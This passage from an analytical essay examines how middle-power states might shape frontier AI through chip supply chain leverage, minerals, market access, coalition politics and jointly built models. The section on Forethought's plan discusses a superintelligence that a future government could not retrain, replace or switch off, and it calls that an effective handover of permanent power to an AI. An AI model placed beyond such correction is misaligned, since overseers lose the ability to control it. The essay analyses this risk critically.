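The chip supply chain is the most powerful of these levers because few companies could replace its main suppliers. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90 per cent, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean.

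But the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have trouble using their control over parts of the chip supply chain against the United States. ASML sells most of its best machines to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, so a Dutch embargo meant to put pressure on Washington would hurt TSMC first. If Taiwan or South Korea withheld chips, it would be defying the United States, which is Taiwan's main arms supplier and has about 28,500 troops in South Korea. ASML also makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so the US government could block its export.

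Because China already cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, a wider ban would slow the United States more than China, and American officials would say it helped Beijing. An embargo would also leave existing chips running, so the coalition could slow the growth of frontier computing over several years but could hardly stop a training run next month.

Such bans have had mixed results. When Japan tightened controls on exports of three chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Korean factories kept running and their owners looked for other suppliers. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and China blocked exports of the company's chips from its Chinese plants. Within weeks carmakers were warning of stoppages, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. Cutting off a component can clearly do harm quickly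 when buyers hold small stocks, but in that case a great power imposed the ban and the Netherlands backed down.

Minerals probably give these states less leverage over frontier development than they seem to. The South African and Congolese governments both linked minerals to AI in their September speeches. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines well over half the world's cobalt and much of its tantalum, which goes into small electronic parts, and South Africa mines most of the world's platinum. But using these minerals to stop frontier training would endanger the share in AI that both governments want.

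A cobalt boycott would also be slow and poorly aimed. Most cobalt goes into batteries, so a boycott would hurt carmakers before AI laboratories. China refines most of the world's cobalt, and Chinese companies own several of the largest mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Congolese government can restrict supply. To earn more from cobalt, it suspended exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October, and the price roughly doubled. But it would have a lot to lose by joining a boycott, because it signed a minerals partnership with the United States in December 2025, while Washington was mediating in its conflict with Rwanda.

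Market access is easier to use as leverage. A ban on unsafe models would cut a company's income within weeks, and the EU already has the laws and officials to impose one. But the US could retaliate. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A ban would also hurt the country that imposed it. A country that banned Claude Mythos, for example, would lose a good tool for finding flaws in its own software.

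Withholding talent would be the slowest way for non-frontier states to exert pressure. Scher and colleagues quote the head of an Amazon laboratory who would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge budget. Many such people come from non-frontier states, but those states cannot order them home. The United Arab Emirates could switch off a data centre it hosts at once, but about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is under American control, and much of the rest is Chinese. Hosting would give states more influence under a treaty. Scher and colleagues mention moving important AI facilities to third countries, which could seize or destroy them if their owner withdrew from the treaty.

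### Would the coalition hold together?

Leicht makes the main objection to the middle-power draft in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He praises its honesty about what success would take, but thinks any member would gain greatly by defecting and sees no way to back down. He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal". He also argues that open attempts from abroad to constrain American companies make Washington more hostile to treaties in general.

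Invented numbers can illustrate the difficulty. Suppose success is worth 50 units to each member, American retaliation takes 5 from each, and Washington offers 10 to any member that leaves. A small member that believes the coalition will succeed without it has reason to leave, since leaving is worth 60 and staying 45. If losing an important member such as the Netherlands would wreck the plan, that country would get only 10 by leaving, so it should stay if it expects the coalition to succeed with its help. But if the coalition had only a one-in-five chance even with the Dutch inside, staying would be worth an expected 5, and the Netherlands would also do better to leave.

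Supporters reply that states acting jointly would share the harm from retaliation, and that heavy penalties could discourage defectors. They also say the plan ultimately needs governments deeply convinced of the danger. Leicht seems right about today's governments. Only a few of the September speeches dealt with frontier risk at any length, and "explore creating" an institution is a much weaker commitment than an embargo on the United States. A serious accident might change that, but the draft would work best if states adopted it early, before the leading powers thought victory was close.

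### Keeping access and asking for guarantees

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, advises middle powers, mainly democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, to help the United States stay ahead of China and to demand continued access to frontier AI in return. This strategy does not depend on stopping anyone from developing frontier AI. Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence, and it considers an extreme case in which the United States produces 99 per cent of world output.

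They could host data centres for AI companies in exchange for guaranteed access, buy large stakes in the companies, use AI so widely that losing them as customers would hurt, and support American foreign policy. They would also need an alternative if Washington shut them out. Forethought says they should be ready to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China in that case, though it admits this is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable. Later they might demand "kill switches" on American data centres. Unlike the switch Mottley wanted, these would let allies destroy the data centres if the United States broke its promise.

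Access to AI might be enough to keep these countries rich. Making much money from AI takes factories, workers, suppliers and trusted brands, and most of those are outside the United States. If AI companies also competed on price, a good share of the profit could go to other countries.

The second part of the plan is a fallback in case access fails. Middle powers would insist that any American superintelligence be built to refuse to take part in attacking them or interfering with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than its allies.

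The biggest problem, which Forethought itself identifies, is that the guarantee binds only if a future American government cannot retrain, replace or switch off the system. Americans would in effect be handing permanent military and political power to an AI, which many of them would consider insane. Inspectors could not verify the guarantee by examining one training run, because they would have to establish that no group of people and other AIs could ever overcome the system. The reply is that the handover could happen gradually, and that the first part of the plan might succeed by itself. This is a weak defence of the guarantee, but it is a reasonable case for the strategy, because better access would be useful even if the guarantee never came.

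The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 was a small test of European access to frontier AI. According to *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey), the order came ten days after European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access to Mythos 5, and the US government lifted it on 1 July. A contract with Anthropic would not have protected that access, because the company had to obey its government. The quick reversal is mildly encouraging, though there is little sign that European leverage caused it.

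Forethought's plan also does little about the risk of an accident. It lists a demand for a slowdown but allows that Washington might refuse, and in the meantime the middle powers would be helping the United States win the race.

### Building a frontier model together

The other strategy is for these states to develop frontier AI themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), the memo behind Yoshua Bengio's warning to mid-sized economies, proposes that such countries pool computing power, talent and data to build a frontier model that they would govern jointly.

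The case for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many countries share the result. The cost of running it rises with use, so each country can pay for its own share. Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading training run to cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and the computers for it to cost more than $20 billion. Few middle powers would pay that much alone, but a group of ten could split the cost.

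They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. This overstates the available pool because it includes people who have spent their careers in California. The authors hope good salaries, powerful computers and an inspiring purpose would bring some of these researchers home.

Building some of the hardware is already government policy. At the time of the memo, the EU planned five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 specialised chips. The jointly governed frontier model, however, was the memo's proposal.

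The main objection is that the partnership would still be too small. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that Europe has about a tenth of the AI computing power that the United States has in operation, and that a large gap is likely to remain until at least 2030. They reply that new techniques allow data centres in different countries to work on one training run, so Sweden, for example, could contribute cheap low-carbon electricity and skilled researchers while another member contributed chips. They concede that the newest techniques are unproven at the scale of the largest models and do not increase the number of chips available. Abecassis and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the leaders while spending less. Models that close to the leaders would be good enough for most public services, though perhaps not for cyber defence, where the leading model has the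 advantage.

Other researchers prefer less expensive cooperation. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, considers full independence unattainable and recommends partnerships between countries with different strengths. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* favours binding agreements on public purchasing, which would give the countries' own companies reliable customers and could operate inside or alongside Pax Silica. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for national "sovereign AI" strategies. Any of these approaches might improve a country's bargaining position, but they would not directly limit what American or Chinese laboratories train.

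A model built jointly by several countries would not limit frontier development either, and it might add another competitor to the race. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey reply that access alone gives a country no say over how developers train and test a system, whereas members of a partnership could reward honesty in training and set their own pace. They do not claim the partnership would be cautious by default. Its members would want results for the billions they spent, and voters might object if the model stayed behind its rivals for the sake of safety.

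The partnership also conflicts with a cap, because a competitive frontier model would need far more than 10²⁴ operations and the MIRI draft would forbid it. A government that had just paid for such a model would have a new reason to vote against the treaty, but it would also have something valuable to give up in negotiations.
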